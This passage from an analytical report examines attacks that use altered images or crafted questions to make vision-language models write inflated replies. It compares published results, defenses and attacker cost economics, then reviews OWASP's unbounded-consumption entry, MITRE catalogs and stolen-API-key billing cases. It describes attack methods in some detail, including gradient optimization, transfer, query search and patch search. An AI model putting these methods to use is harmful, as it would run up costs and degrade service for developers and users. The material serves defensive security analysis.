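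The verbose-text induction attack worked equally well on BLIP-2 and Qwen2-VL, making each write 1,024 tokens. The ratio of attacked to normal reply length is 19 times as large for BLIP-2 as for Qwen2-VL because BLIP-2's normal caption is only about six words long.

A reply can grow by a larger multiple yet cause a smaller loss, because it adds fewer tokens. Fu and colleagues paired images they had made for the question "What is shown in this image?" with other questions. When asked which planet is closest to the Sun, the model wrote 129 tokens instead of 10, which is 12.9 times as many but only 119 extra. When asked to describe the image, it wrote 550 instead of 129, an extra 421 tokens, though only 4.3 times as many.

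The same attack on the same model can also give very different results in different papers. For Verbose Images on InstructBLIP with MS-COCO pictures:

| Who ran the test | Steps | Cap | Normal reply | Inflated reply | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 1,000 | 512 | 64 | 140 | 2.2 |
| Fu and colleagues | 300 | 1,024 | 86 | 332 | 3.9 |
| Luo and colleagues | 5,000 | 1,024 | 12 | 1,004 | 86 |

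The prompt, the number of steps and the decoding method all differed, so we can't tell from the table which mattered most. But a new attack's lead over Verbose Images clearly depends heavily on how well the researchers ran Verbose Images. In Luo and colleagues' test, their method beat it by only 1% on InstructBLIP. Verbose Images is also no longer a strong baseline, since *ChronoPatch*, a black-box attack, beat it in seven of eight settings.

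At the lamp shop, a cap of 1,024 tokens means any attack can stretch replies to at most about 10 times their normal length if they normally run to 100 tokens, but only about twice if they normally run to 500.

Response time can grow by a much smaller factor than token count when the input takes long to process. The survey reports that VidDoS, an attack on video models, multiplied the number of tokens by more than 205 but the response time by only about 15. The model presumably spends a good deal of time processing the video before it writes anything, with or without the attack.

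### How much the laboratory conditions matter

These five attacks mostly target open models of 8 billion parameters or fewer, all released by mid-2025. Larger models seem somewhat harder to attack. RECITE's success rate with a single repeated word fell from 100% on the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to 90% on the 32-billion one, and from 98% on the smaller LLaVA model to 78% on the larger one. An attacker with more computing time could probably make up some of this modest decline. The tests don't show whether current models, which are often much larger and trained differently, fall into loops as easily.

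Greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token, seems a less serious limitation. It could exaggerate the results, because many services sample randomly and a random choice might break a loop. But Gao and colleagues used random sampling in 2024, and LingoLoop still produced more than 1,000 tokens at every sampling setting tested. Random sampling weakened Hidden Tail more, with the share of replies reaching the cap on Qwen2.5-VL-7B falling from 72% to 45%.

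Changing the question shortens replies more. Replies to LingoLoop's images reached the 2,048-token cap with the question the images were made for, but only 550 to 611 tokens with other requests to describe the picture. Questions in Chinese, French and Japanese produced 579 to 682 tokens. This mostly limits planted images, since an attacker who uploads the picture can choose the question.

For at least some attacks, the time needed to prepare an image is not much of an obstacle. Gao, Zhang and colleagues report that RECITE takes 15 seconds to prepare an image on the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, and that the reply to such an image then took 88 seconds on an NVIDIA A4000. By those figures, the first use of the image already wastes more computing time than the preparation took. LingoLoop needs more computation because it generates a reply at each of its 300 steps. At up to 1,020 tokens a step,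 that is at most about 306,000 tokens, not counting the gradient calculations. Each use of the image wastes about 950 tokens, so the attacker might have to use it some 320 times to waste as many tokens as the preparation took. That is a lot of requests for one person with a grudge to send, but a planted picture that thousands of people see could reach that number.

Fu and colleagues measured time and energy on a single GPU, so those figures have the same limits as the laptop measurements described earlier. But the token counts should also hold on a busy server.

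A service could also check for repetition, which most of these tests left out. Under standard settings that discourage repeated words, LingoLoop's replies still reached 1,024 tokens. One of these settings, a ban on repeating any pair of tokens, also tripled the length of normal replies, from 68 tokens to 207. A filter that looked for three-word sequences appearing more than five times caught 68% of LingoLoop's replies, but Fu and colleagues don't report how many legitimate replies it would flag. Gao, Zhang and colleagues had more success with a penalty that grows as a sequence recurs in the recent text. It shortened RECITE's replies by more than half on average and barely changed the length of normal ones, but the researchers warn that a heavy penalty can reduce the quality of ordinary answers.

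The newer attacks also depend more on the attacker having the exact model being targeted. LingoLoop images made for Qwen2.5-VL-7B raised the 32-billion-parameter version's replies from 195 tokens to 357, while random noise raised them to 231. Hidden Tail images made for the same 7-billion-parameter model never pushed replies to the length cap on any of five other models, including the smaller and larger versions of Qwen2.5-VL.

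## What adversarial images achieve against commercial services

An attacker who doesn't have a model's weights can't calculate its gradients, so the white-box methods that drive small open models to their output caps don't work directly on a closed service. The attacker can instead use transfer, which means preparing an image on an open model and hoping the closed one reacts the same way, or query search, which means sending many versions of a picture to the service and keeping the changes that lengthen the reply. Researchers report gains of 7% to 81.5% on commercial models with these two methods.

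Fu and colleagues consider query search impractical because it takes so many requests that it would be expensive and the provider would probably notice. They therefore tested LingoLoop on commercial models only by transfer, which requires no requests to the target before the attack itself.

### Images prepared on an open model

Fu and colleagues used Qwen2.5-VL-7B to alter 50 MS-COCO photographs with their LingoLoop attack, then submitted them to GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The replies had 22.7% more words on GPT-4o and 30.6% more on Gemini. The baseline appears to be an earlier attack, Verbose Images, rather than unaltered photographs, so these percentages don't show how much longer than normal the replies were. The word counts also leave out any hidden reasoning, which the provider would bill as output.

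LingoLoop images made on the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL also lengthened replies from a larger open model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B. The replies were 83% longer than normal and 15% longer than those produced by Verbose Images. Images made on InternVL3-8B lengthened Qwen2.5-VL-32B's replies by only 50%, even though InternVL3-8B is itself built on a Qwen2.5 language model.

*Multimodal Resource-Exhaustion Attacks on Vision-Language Models via Joint Pixel-Prompt Optimization* describes JPPO, an attack that alters both the image and the question. It uses an open model's gradients to change pixel values by at most 8, the usual limit, and builds a question of up to 200 words partly from fragments of the model's own replies. With access to the target's weights and an output cap of 512 tokens, JPPO lengthened Qwen2.5-VL-7B's replies to MS-COCO pictures from 80 words to 441.

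JPPO also transferred well among five small open models. Attacks made for one model and used on another produced replies averaging 5.15 times their normal length, and added about half as much response time as attacks made for the target model. Every pair of models showed some slowdown.

The attacks had much less effect on the commercial services. On June 29, 2026, the researchers sent 500 pairs of normal and attacked requests to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, and another 500 to Qwen2.5-VL-72B on Alibaba's cloud, repeating each pair three times. The median attacked reply was 1.07 times its normal length on Gemini and 1.12 times on Qwen. About 19% of the Gemini cases and 24% of the Qwen cases were more than 1.2 times the normal length.

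Some of that small gain may come from the question's wording. A 200-word question with no attack in it lengthened Qwen2.5-VL-7B's replies from 80 words to 103. On four of the five open models, changing only the question raised energy use more than changing only the image did. For BLIP-2, the altered image alone produced 83 words, the altered question alone 212, and the two together 373. JPPO also requires the attacker to control the question, so it doesn't suit an image planted for other people to submit.

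### Other users on a shared test service

The JPPO experiments tested how image attacks affect other users, on a service the researchers ran themselves. Four GPUs, each with its own copy of the model, took requests from one queue, and ordinary traffic kept them 80% busy. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the service became overloaded once about 5 or 6% of requests were hostile, which was fewer than three hostile requests a minute.

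At that level, the 95th-percentile response time for ordinary requests rose to 43 to 48 times normal. Limiting each user to five requests a minute, with bursts of at most two, reduced this to 13 to 16 times normal. The attacker's average rate was below the limit, but requests that arrived close together exceeded the burst allowance. A safety filter that checked the questions rejected only 1.2% of those written for this model, since nothing in them looked harmful.

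These delays are weak evidence of what would happen at a large provider. The tests ran with continuous batching turned off, so each long reply occupied a whole GPU, and the attacker had the exact model the service was running. A reply 7% longer than normal would barely affect other users' waits.

### Query search with token probabilities

*VLMInferSlow* estimates the missing gradient. It adds faint random noise to the picture, sends the noisy versions to the model, and scores each result. Averaging the noise patterns, weighted by their scores, shows roughly which pixel changes help.

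The score combines the length of the reply, the probability of the end-of-sequence token, and how evenly the model spreads its probability over the 100 most likely tokens. The last two require token probabilities, which a service may not return. *VLMInferSlow* assumes that the service does, and describes this as normal practice among commercial providers.

The main experiments used the open models Flamingo, BLIP, GIT and Florence. On MS-COCO pictures, replies became 52 to 128% longer. Verbose Images transferred from other models had almost no effect on these four, changing reply length by −7% to +8%.

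Withholding the probabilities would weaken the attack but not stop it. On Flamingo, a search guided only by reply length achieved a 64% increase, half the 128% achieved with the full score. Some of the gains may also occur because models react to any change in the image, since ordinary JPEG compression made BLIP's replies 29% longer, compared with 72% for the attack.

The number of queries is a bigger obstacle. The search runs for 500 rounds and needs at least two queries per round, so one image takes at least 1,000. The researchers acknowledge that this limits the attack on services that restrict how often a user can send requests.

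### ChronoPatch

*ChronoPatch* needs to see only the model's finished reply. It places small patches that together cover at most 5% of the image, rather than spreading faint changes across all of it. The search starts with random patterns and positions, keeps those that produce the longest replies, and combines and varies them over many rounds. A second stage makes the patches less conspicuous while keeping the reply well above its normal length. The researchers say the patches may still be visible.

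The main experiments used 1,000 pictures from each of three collections and a cap of 1,024 tokens for most models. On MS-COCO, InternVL3-8B's average reply reached 1,022 tokens, 320% longer than normal and almost exactly at the cap. Qwen3-VL-8B averaged 938 tokens, an increase of 133%. Its replies normally run to about 400 tokens, so the cap allowed an increase of at most 154%. LLaVA-v1.5-7B's replies grew by only 45%. (The lengths reported for BLIP, the fourth model, don't match the percentages, so they are best left out.)

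The two models with the largest increases mostly produced repeated text. In InternVL3's replies, the share of four-token sequences that were repeats rose from 8% to 66%. The tests used greedy decoding with no setting to discourage repetition, which probably made loops easier to start. On Qwen3-VL-8B, trying random patches pushed the reply to the length cap for 63% of pictures, compared with 96% for the full search. That model seems easy to send into a loop, so the result may be due more to the model and its settings than to the search.

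Larger models were harder to attack. The researchers ran the same attack on four sizes of Qwen3-VL and counted how often a search reached the cap within 500 queries.

| Model | Reached the cap within 500 queries | Average queries to reach the cap | Final increase in length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 92% | 312 | 183% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 82% | 461 | 172% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 69% | 794 | 133% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 36% | 1,093 | 110% |

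The final increases are still large, so size alone doesn't protect a model from a patient attacker. But attacks limited to 500 queries worked nearly every time on the smallest model and failed on almost two-thirds of pictures for the largest.

### The test on three commercial services

The researchers then attacked three commercial APIs with at most 500 queries for each.

| Service | Increase in reply length | Response time, as a multiple of normal |
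|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 81.5% | 2.25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 42.4% | 1.82 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37.6% | 2.29 |

These are the best published results for an image attack on a commercial service in which the attacker sees only the service's replies. They are much lower than InternVL3's 320%, and closer to what one would expect from a short search, based on the larger Qwen3-VL models.

It is hard to know how far to trust the commercial results because *ChronoPatch* doesn't report how many images were tested. It is also unclear whether the 500 queries were for each image or for the whole test of a service. If they were for the whole test, the sample must have been tiny, since an image took an average of 794 queries to reach the cap on Qwen3-VL-8B. The paper also omits the actual reply lengths and any margin of error.

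Chance could matter a good deal here, because commercial models usually vary their replies to the same request. A search that keeps the picture with the longest of several hundred replies will favor pictures that happened to get a long one. The researchers say they compared altered and original pictures in randomized pairs of requests. This would remove the bias if they made the comparison after the search, but they don't report how many pairs they used.

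JPPO's result for the same Gemini model, a median increase of 7% across 500 cases, is lower but much better documented. The two results needn't conflict, because *ChronoPatch* searched against Gemini directly, while JPPO transferred its inputs from open models. Nearly a fifth of JPPO's cases still gained more than 20%. A few images chosen by search could plausibly gain 42% while a typical transferred image gains very little.

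### Why Claude's response time rose so much

Claude's replies grew by 37.6% but took 2.29 times as long. At the model's usual writing speed and initial wait, the extra length would have increased the time by at most 37.6%. The average time per token, including the initial wait, rose by 66% on Claude, 28% on Gemini and 24% on ChatGPT-5.

Image processing shouldn't account for this, because the patches don't change the picture's dimensions and so shouldn't change the number of image tokens. On the researchers' own GPUs, response time and reply length rose by similar amounts. InternVL3's replies were 320% longer and took 293% more time.

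The extra delay most likely arose because the service was busier during some requests than others. With a small sample, a few slow replies could shift the average a lot. The model may also have done extra reasoning that the token count left out, though the researchers say they used the provider's own count. Either way, the delay is weak evidence of extra computation. The developer pays by the token, so 37.6% is the safer figure for the loss.

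### Resizing, compression and early stopping

A service may resize or compress an image before the model receives it. This matters most for transferred images, because the attacker prepares them without seeing how the service processes images. A query search runs against the service itself, so the 81.5% on ChatGPT-5 already includes the effect of any routine processing.

When the *ChronoPatch* researchers processed finished attack images in ways the search hadn't encountered, the effect on Qwen3-VL-8B shrank by roughly half. The increase in reply length fell from 111% to 68% with random resizing and padding, 59% with JPEG compression, 56% with blurring, and 45% with a reduced number of color levels. (The starting figure of 111% matches their result for patches covering 3% of the picture, which may be why it is lower than the 133% in the main test.)

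A rule that stopped replies once they became repetitive ended only 29 of 100 attacked replies on Qwen3-VL and 26 on InternVL3, shortening the average attacked reply by 27% and 36% respectively. A penalty on repeated words shortened attacked replies by 45% and 66%, but it also changed 94 of 100 normal replies on Qwen3-VL and 51 on InternVL3. Many operators would hesitate to alter that many normal replies to defend against an attack they may never see.

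The replies JPPO induces rarely loop, so early stopping reduced their length, time and energy by less than 4% on average. Nine other defenses, mostly forms of compression, resizing and filtering, reduced them by an average of 5%. These measures don't stop JPPO on a model whose weights the attacker has. JPPO had little effect on Gemini to begin with.

### When the search pays for itself

A query search costs money before it does any harm. Suppose the attacker pays for the search and then plants the finished picture where other people will submit it. If each search query costs as much as one normal reply, and we ignore the cost of input, the attacker breaks even after

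number of reuses = search queries ÷ relative increase in length.

The attacker spends more than the victims lose until about 614 reuses for ChatGPT-5 (500 ÷ 0.815) and about 1,330 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 (500 ÷ 0.376).

Input costs raise these numbers, because the attacker pays for the picture in every search query, while altering the picture does not increase the victim's input bill. In the earlier example of 1,500 input tokens and a 100-token reply, output is a quarter of the cost, so the attacker needs four times as many reuses.

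| Service | Reuses needed, output cost only | Reuses needed, with input cost |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 614 | about 2,450 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 1,180 | about 4,720 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1,330 | about 5,320 |

The replies also get longer as the search succeeds, so later queries cost more. A longer search could be much worse value. On LLaVA-v1.5-7B, the final gain was only 45%, and 20,000 queries achieved about 92% of it. Even if input were free, the attacker would need to reuse the image about 48,000 times to recover the cost of those queries.

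Both the attacker's costs and the victims' losses are small. At the price of GPT-6.2 Astra, 500 search queries cost about $8, which is hardly a deterrent, but making a 100-token reply 81.5% longer adds only a third of a cent to the bill. The model would have to process the image about 307,000 times to cost the victims $1,000, or about 77,000 times if replies normally ran to 400 tokens.

Other people will probably ask different questions about a planted image than the one the attacker used to create it. *ChronoPatch* kept the question fixed during each search and predicts that reuse will work under matching conditions. LingoLoop's images produced only about a quarter as many extra tokens when the question changed to another request for a description. If a *ChronoPatch* image lost as much of its effect, the break-even point for ChatGPT-5 would rise to nearly 10,000 reuses, with input included.

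Deduplication (recognizing a picture the service has already processed and reusing the stored answer) could prevent the attacker from ever breaking even, as with the marketplace that stores one description of each photograph. Partial caching also helps. JPPO calculates that its test service running Qwen2.5-VL-7B would avoid overload if it answered 35 to 50% of repeated attack requests from storage.

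An attacker who transfers an input made for another model does not have to search for a new one. Preparing a JPPO input for Qwen2.5-VL-7B took about 56 minutes on one consumer GPU, and after about 35 uses the extra energy used by the replies exceeded the energy used in preparation. That calculation applies only to the model the input was made for. Gemini's median increase was 7%, so each use would waste far less energy there.

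The attacker may also get someone else to pay for the search. On a free application built on a metered API, the developer pays for every query, so the attacker causes a loss from the first one. However, the altered picture adds little to that loss. An 81.5% longer reply raises the cost of a request from 1.6 cents to 1.9, so six ordinary requests cost the developer about as much as five with the altered picture. A plain written request for a long answer might cost the developer more, and it requires no search. Usage limits would also slow the search. At ten queries an hour, 500 queries take 50 hours.

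An image tuned to one version of a model may not affect the next, and none of these experiments tested the models that most customers would choose now. OpenAI has since replaced ChatGPT-5 with newer models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, and Anthropic has replaced Claude Sonnet 4.6 with Sonnet 5.5. Google has released newer Gemini models than 3.1 Pro Preview. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the targets in the LingoLoop test, are older still, and Qwen3-VL has succeeded the Qwen2.5-VL family.

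## Unbounded consumption as a recognized application-security risk

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) named the overuse of language models as an application-security risk in 2023, the year before Gao and colleagues published Verbose Images. OWASP is a nonprofit that publishes free guidance on writing secure software, and it is best known for its list of ten major risks in web applications. Its GenAI Security Project maintains a similar list for applications built on large language models (LLMs), the text models inside most VLMs.

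Auditors and corporate buyers treat OWASP's lists as a baseline, according to Respan (2026), a company that sells tools for testing AI applications. The lists have no legal force, since OWASP is not a regulator. A firm that sells an assistant like the lamp shop's to banks will probably still have to answer questions about the list, though the lamp shop itself may never hear of it.

### From denial of service to unbounded consumption

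OWASP's 2023 list ranked "Model Denial of Service" fourth and "Model Theft" tenth. The 2025 edition, dated November 18, 2024, combined the two as "Unbounded Consumption" and ranked it last. In the edition of August 3, 2026, it rose to sixth, still below the narrower denial-of-service entry's 2023 rank.

OWASP numbers each entry by its position in the list, so the same label can refer to different risks in documents that use different editions. LLM06 meant "Excessive Agency" (giving a model too much power to act) in the 2025 edition and means unbounded consumption in the current one. OWASP's website was also out of date for a while. Eric (2026), in *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽*, found on August 12 that the list's main page still presented the 2025 edition as the latest.

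OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* (2025) describes the risk as arising when an application lets users "conduct excessive and uncontrolled inferences", where an inference is one run of the model. The possible harms are denial of service, financial loss, model theft and slower service, so an application can have the problem without going offline.

Denial of wallet is one of the entry's seven examples. Three others concern copying the model or extracting information about how it works. For example, an attacker can send many questions and train another model on the answers. This belongs under the same heading because it also takes many queries, but it otherwise has little in common with inflating a reply. The copier wants informative answers and may pay full price for them. The provider then makes its normal profit on the computing but loses some of the model's commercial value. Some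 of the concern behind the entry's rank is therefore about model copying and extraction rather than bills or outages.

### Who is "the provider"?

OWASP writes that denial of wallet leads to "unsustainable financial burdens on the provider". On a metered API, however, the developer pays for an inflated reply.

In one of OWASP's attack scenarios, an attacker exploits the pay-per-use pricing of cloud AI services and leaves "the service provider" with the costs. OWASP may mean whoever provides the application to its users, which would make sense in a list written for people who build applications. Tenable's *What You Must Know About the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications* reads it this way, warning that an attacker can run up costs for "your company". But the phrase sounds more like the cloud company, and a developer who read it that way might think Google would pay the bill and leave the output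 cap at its maximum.

The definition is clearer about who should act. It places the fault in an application that allows excessive use, so whoever builds and runs that application is responsible for limiting use. This is unambiguous on a free chat site, where the same company supplies both the model and the application, but the ambiguity matters a good deal for the lamp shop.

### What the 2025 measures would do about a long reply

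OWASP's 2025 entry recommends 15 measures. Some address copying or accessing the model's files, and several of the others do little about long replies to normal-looking requests.

| Measure in the 2025 entry | Likely effect on inflated replies |
|---|---|
| Limits on input size | None on a verbose image, which has the same dimensions as the original |
| Hiding token probabilities | Makes some query searches less effective |
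| Limits on requests per user | Fewer inflated replies, each as long as before |
| Timeouts | Shorter replies, if the provider stops generating when the application gives up |
| Usage monitoring | Earlier detection, if the developer tracks tokens as well as requests |
| Adding capacity automatically | Shorter waits, but a larger bill for a company that rents its own GPUs |

Hiding token probabilities is presumably on the list to make models harder to copy, but it would also weaken, though not stop, image attacks that rely on those probabilities, such as *VLMInferSlow*.

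Neither an output cap nor a spending limit appears by name among the 15 measures. The closest is a recommendation to manage resources so that no single user or request consumes too much. A developer could reasonably take this to include an output cap, but someone using the list as a checklist could limit the size of uploads and the number of requests and still allow replies of 128,000 tokens.

### Cost asymmetry in the 2026 edition

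The 2026 edition shifts the emphasis from outages to cost asymmetry, the gap between what an attacker spends and what the victim loses. OWASP writes that attackers can trigger "disproportionately expensive computation at negligible cost to themselves" (quoted in Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, 2026). It lists crafted prompts, stolen credentials and manipulated workflows as methods. The definition still includes outages and model copying, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026).

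This emphasis fits the economics of hosted models better than the old one, because a visitor to a free assistant can cost its developer money without slowing the service. Even ordinary replies create this gap between what the visitor and the developer pay, and longer replies widen it.

Invicti lists three things that multiply the cost of a single crafted input: models that reason at length, multimodal requests, and chains of tools connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking AI applications to outside software and data. Eilon Cohen of Pillar Security told ReversingLabs, a software-security company, that one user request can turn into "dozens or hundreds of operations behind the scenes", and that an agent stuck in a loop can exhaust a budget even without an attacker.

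The warning about multimodal requests seems to be mostly about input. *淺談OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications-Unbounded Consumption* (jj900314, 2026) attributes it to the extra data in high-resolution pictures, audio or video. Verbose images, which are altered to produce long replies, raise the cost of the output instead. Shrinking every photograph would save a developer money on ordinary uploads, but an altered photograph that still worked after resizing could produce a reply of the maximum length the cap allows.

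An application's own usage limits don't stop someone who has stolen its API key. A visitor to the lamp shop's website can only send requests through the shop's software, which sets the output cap and counts the visitor's questions. A thief with the shop's key can send requests directly to the provider, choose the highest output cap the model allows, and run up costs without an altered image. The shop then has to rely on the provider's controls, such as a spending limit on the key or the whole account.

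### Token-aware limits and spending caps

OWASP now recommends token-aware cost controls, spending caps, and circuit breakers that halt an agent's task when its consumption becomes abnormal. Eric, who worked from OWASP's 2026 document, reports that OWASP no longer considers traditional request-rate limits enough. The document still includes them. Infosecurity Magazine lists request quotas and restrictions on the model's network access among the document's measures, and both were in the 2025 entry.

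A token-aware limit caps how many tokens each user consumes instead of how many requests they make. The lamp shop could give each visitor 20,000 output tokens a day, which would cost 80 cents at GPT-6.2 Astra's price. An ordinary visitor could receive 200 replies of 100 tokens, far more than anyone needs to replace a lamp. An attacker who gets replies of 5,000 tokens would reach the limit after four. The shop can also count hidden reasoning toward the limit, because providers bill it as output.

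A visitor can exceed the limit if the software checks it only between requests. With an output cap of 128,000 tokens, a visitor who had used nothing could receive one reply costing $5.12, more than six times the daily allowance. Several requests sent at once could also all pass the check before any of them finished. The shop can prevent most of this overspending by capping each reply at no more than the visitor's remaining allowance and reserving those tokens until the reply ends.

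Cohen's more detailed recommendations are budgets for each user and session, limits on an agent's steps and tool calls, timeouts, and limits on simultaneous requests. Most of these are ordinary engineering measures. None of them depends on recognizing an attack, which is probably their main advantage over the image filters and repetition checks that researchers have tried.

### How OWASP arrived at sixth place

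Before 2026, OWASP ranked the risks by a vote of practitioners. For the new edition, it also collected records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI. The project's leaders built classifiers to sort the records, 6,639 of which (86%) contained enough detail to be sorted. The vote counts for three-quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one-quarter.

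ReversingLabs reports that the project leaders gave the vote more weight because they consider the list a consensus product and didn't want one noisy year of data to overrule the practitioners. They say the data's one-quarter weight is enough to move an entry by a tier when the vote and the data differ widely.

Two other entries ranked very differently in the vote and the incident data. Prompt injection, in which an input makes the model behave in a way its developer didn't intend, came first in the vote but would have missed the top ten on incidents alone. OWASP attributes this to a "defense effect": developers work so hard against these attacks that fewer successful ones reach the databases. Misinformation ranked near the bottom of the vote but near the top of the incident data, and finished seventh.

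No source found for this report ranks unbounded consumption separately by practitioner vote and by incident data. The closest evidence is a remark by Mend.io (2026), in *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, that the entry rose "on practitioner weighting" as the cost of overuse became visible on invoices. Mend.io sells security products and doesn't give the underlying figures. If Mend.io is right, the entry rose mainly because of the vote, and the incident record contributed little.

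It isn't possible to work backward from the final position, either. Suppose OWASP had simply averaged the two ranks, weighted three to one. Prompt injection, first in the vote and eleventh at best in the data, would have scored at least

0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5.

OWASP says the vote and the data agreed on sensitive information disclosure. If it came second in both, averaging the ranks would have given it a score of about 2 and first place. It finished second, so OWASP must have used another method. It may have combined the underlying scores, so that a large lead in the vote could outweigh a poor result in the data, or adjusted the order by judgment. Either way, many combinations of vote and evidence could produce a sixth place.

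### What the rank says about frequency and harm

A rank shows the order of the categories but not the distance between them, so the gap between sixth and seventh could be tiny or enormous. Unbounded consumption passed four other entries between the two editions, but that may be because the risk grew or because voters worried less about the other four. Advait Patel, a security engineer, similarly told ReversingLabs that the drop of another entry to last place was "a relative move on a crowded list".

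The incident counts would be more informative, but they would need careful reading too. Vulnerability databases mainly record flaws in particular software products. A shop whose bill triples because visitors got very long replies has no product flaw to report and probably doesn't want to publicize the loss, so such cases may be badly undercounted. Conversely, a bug that lets one malformed request crash a serving program might count as unbounded consumption, even though it doesn't make any reply longer.

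A count would also not measure the size of each loss. One stolen key could cost more than a thousand long answers. To judge how common or harmful inflated replies are, one would need incidents sorted by cause, with the amount lost in each. The sixth-place ranking does show that the people who secure these applications take overuse seriously, and that many buyers will now expect developers to have a way of dealing with it, but it is very weak evidence that anyone is attacking services with altered pictures.

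### MITRE's catalogs

MITRE, an American nonprofit research organization, maintains two related catalogs. ATLAS describes techniques for attacking AI systems, and the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) describes types of flaws in software and hardware. OWASP's *LLM10:2025 無制限の消費 (Unbounded Consumption)* (2025), a Japanese translation of the 2025 entry, lists among its related frameworks two ATLAS techniques, "Denial of ML Service" and "Cost Harvesting", and one weakness, CWE-400, "Uncontrolled Resource Consumption". In the 2026 edition, OWASP moved such links into an appendix that maps all ten risks to nine outside frameworks.

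ATLAS separates two harms that OWASP puts together. Denial of ML service means degrading or shutting down an AI service, for instance with a flood of requests. Cost harvesting means sending useless or computationally intensive inputs to raise the victim's running costs. ATLAS refers to a victim organization, which can be whoever gets the bill, so it avoids OWASP's problem with the word "provider". One attack can still cause both harms, because an attacker who uses up a developer's spending limit also takes the service offline.

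Another weakness, CWE-405, is close to OWASP's new emphasis. MITRE defines it as a product's failure to control situations in which an adversary can make the product use excessive resources without having "to invest equivalent work or otherwise prove authorization". This definition fits the visitor to the lamp shop well, but it mostly excludes an attacker who pays the full metered price for every token.

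But CWE-405 is about availability. CIRCL's *CWE 405*, a copy of the catalog record, lists the consequences as denial of service through amplification or the exhaustion of processors, memory and other resources. It does not list financial loss that leaves the service running. The idea of asymmetry is therefore older than the 2026 list, and OWASP extended it to financial loss.

MITRE makes the product's designers responsible for preventing this weakness. Its advice, as reproduced by Backslash Security, is that an application must allocate resources to clients in proportion to their level of access. For a hosted assistant, that could mean a small daily allowance for anonymous visitors and a larger one for paying customers. ATLAS describes the attacker's behavior, so its definitions of the two techniques don't assign responsibility for limits.

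### Where adversarial images fit

The 2025 OWASP entry does not mention images. Its example of a demanding query involves "complex sequences or intricate language patterns", which suggests text. However, its references include *Sponge Examples*, an early paper on inputs designed to raise a neural network's energy use and response time. ATLAS uses the same kind of input to illustrate cost harvesting. Verbose images are a later version of the idea, designed to lengthen the model's reply. The CWE definitions are too general to mention any type of input.

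The 2026 edition covers hostile images more explicitly under prompt injection, where OWASP added attacks that hide instructions in a picture or an audio file. A verbose image needn't contain any instructions, so a filter that looks for hidden text would find nothing. The image still seems to meet the broad definition of prompt injection, since according to Respan the input doesn't have to be human-readable and only has to change the model's behavior in a way the developer didn't intend.

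The two entries can apply to the same attack, because prompt injection concerns how an attacker influences the model and unbounded consumption concerns what happens as a result. Eric describes a diagram in the 2026 document that groups the ten risks into ways in, amplifiers and final impacts, and unbounded consumption appears to be among the impacts. Under that grouping, an altered photograph of a lamp sent to the shop's assistant would count as prompt injection, and the extra usage it added to the shop's bill would count as unbounded consumption.

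## Recorded cases of cost exhaustion and the simpler methods behind them

Most of the large bills that victims have made public came from stolen access. A thief obtains a company's API key or cloud login and sends requests at the company's expense, which security firms call LLMjacking. The thief usually wants to use or sell the model's answers. None of the victims or investigators cited below mentions an altered image.

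### The early cases

In July 2023, an engineer at Sourcegraph, a company that makes software for understanding code, accidentally published an administrator's access token in a code change. According to Sourcegraph's *Security update*, an outsider used the token on August 30 to take over the administration page of the company's public site. The outsider or an associate built a proxy app that let people directly use the language model behind the site. Anyone who wanted free access could open a Sourcegraph account at no charge and ask the outsider to raise its rate limit. The app and its instructions drew nearly 2 million views.

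Sourcegraph noticed the jump in use and removed the intruder less than seven hours after the takeover. It gave no figure for the cost, but presumably absorbed the loss itself, since free accounts don't pay for tokens. It also temporarily lowered the rate limits for free accounts, which restricted legitimate users.

OWASP cites the Sourcegraph incident as a denial-of-service attack in its 2025 entry on unbounded consumption. It looks more like theft, because Sourcegraph doesn't mention an outage in its account and the people who used the app wanted its answers.

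A year later, attackers stole cloud credentials from a server running a vulnerable version of Laravel, a framework for building websites, and used them to target ten hosted model services. *LLMjacking*, by the cloud-security company Sysdig, describes the attack and estimates that one like it could cost the victim over $46,000 a day if nobody noticed. That is close to the $57,600 a day that an OpenAI Build account could lose on GPT-6.2 Astra at its full token limit.

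Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024) reports that the estimate had passed $100,000 a day by September 2024. Attackers had also begun to switch on models that the account's owner had never enabled, so a company could get a large AI bill without using AI. Some attackers wanted free use for themselves, and others sold access to people who were banned by providers or lived in sanctioned countries.

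### Stolen Gemini keys

In February 2026, a thief used a Google Cloud key belonging to three developers in Mexico to run up $82,314 in Gemini charges within 48 hours. The team normally spent $180 a month. Tom's Hardware reports that the charge would bankrupt the company if Google enforced it, and that a Google representative indicated it would probably stand. Maruccia's *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000* also reports that Google had offered no adjustment.

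Some victims had deliberately made their keys public for another purpose. Website owners have long put keys for services such as Google Maps in the visible code of their pages, as Google instructed. TechRadar reports that the security company CloudSEK found such keys could later start working for Gemini as well.

The owner of a tire-shop website in Brazil describes one case in the forum thread *Unrestricted API key + AI Studio silently enabled Gemini*. The owner created a Maps key in 2021 and enabled Gemini in the same project in late 2025. By the owner's account, there was no warning that the old key would now also work for Gemini. On June 10, 2026, Google charged the owner's card $7,500 within an hour, with another $6,500 pending. The usual bill was about $44 a month.

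Jesse Davies, an AI consultant in Australia, lost about $18,400 overnight through a forgotten key in a published project. The charges far exceeded a $1,400 spending cap, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google Cloud customer wakes up to $18,000+ bill despite $7 budget*. In the thread *Unexpected Gemini API Billing Spike*, a developer describes a $6,909 bill on a key created during a Google training session.

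Three of these victims say how many requests the thief sent, which gives a rough average charge.

| Victim | Charge | Requests | Average charge per request |
|---|---|---|---|
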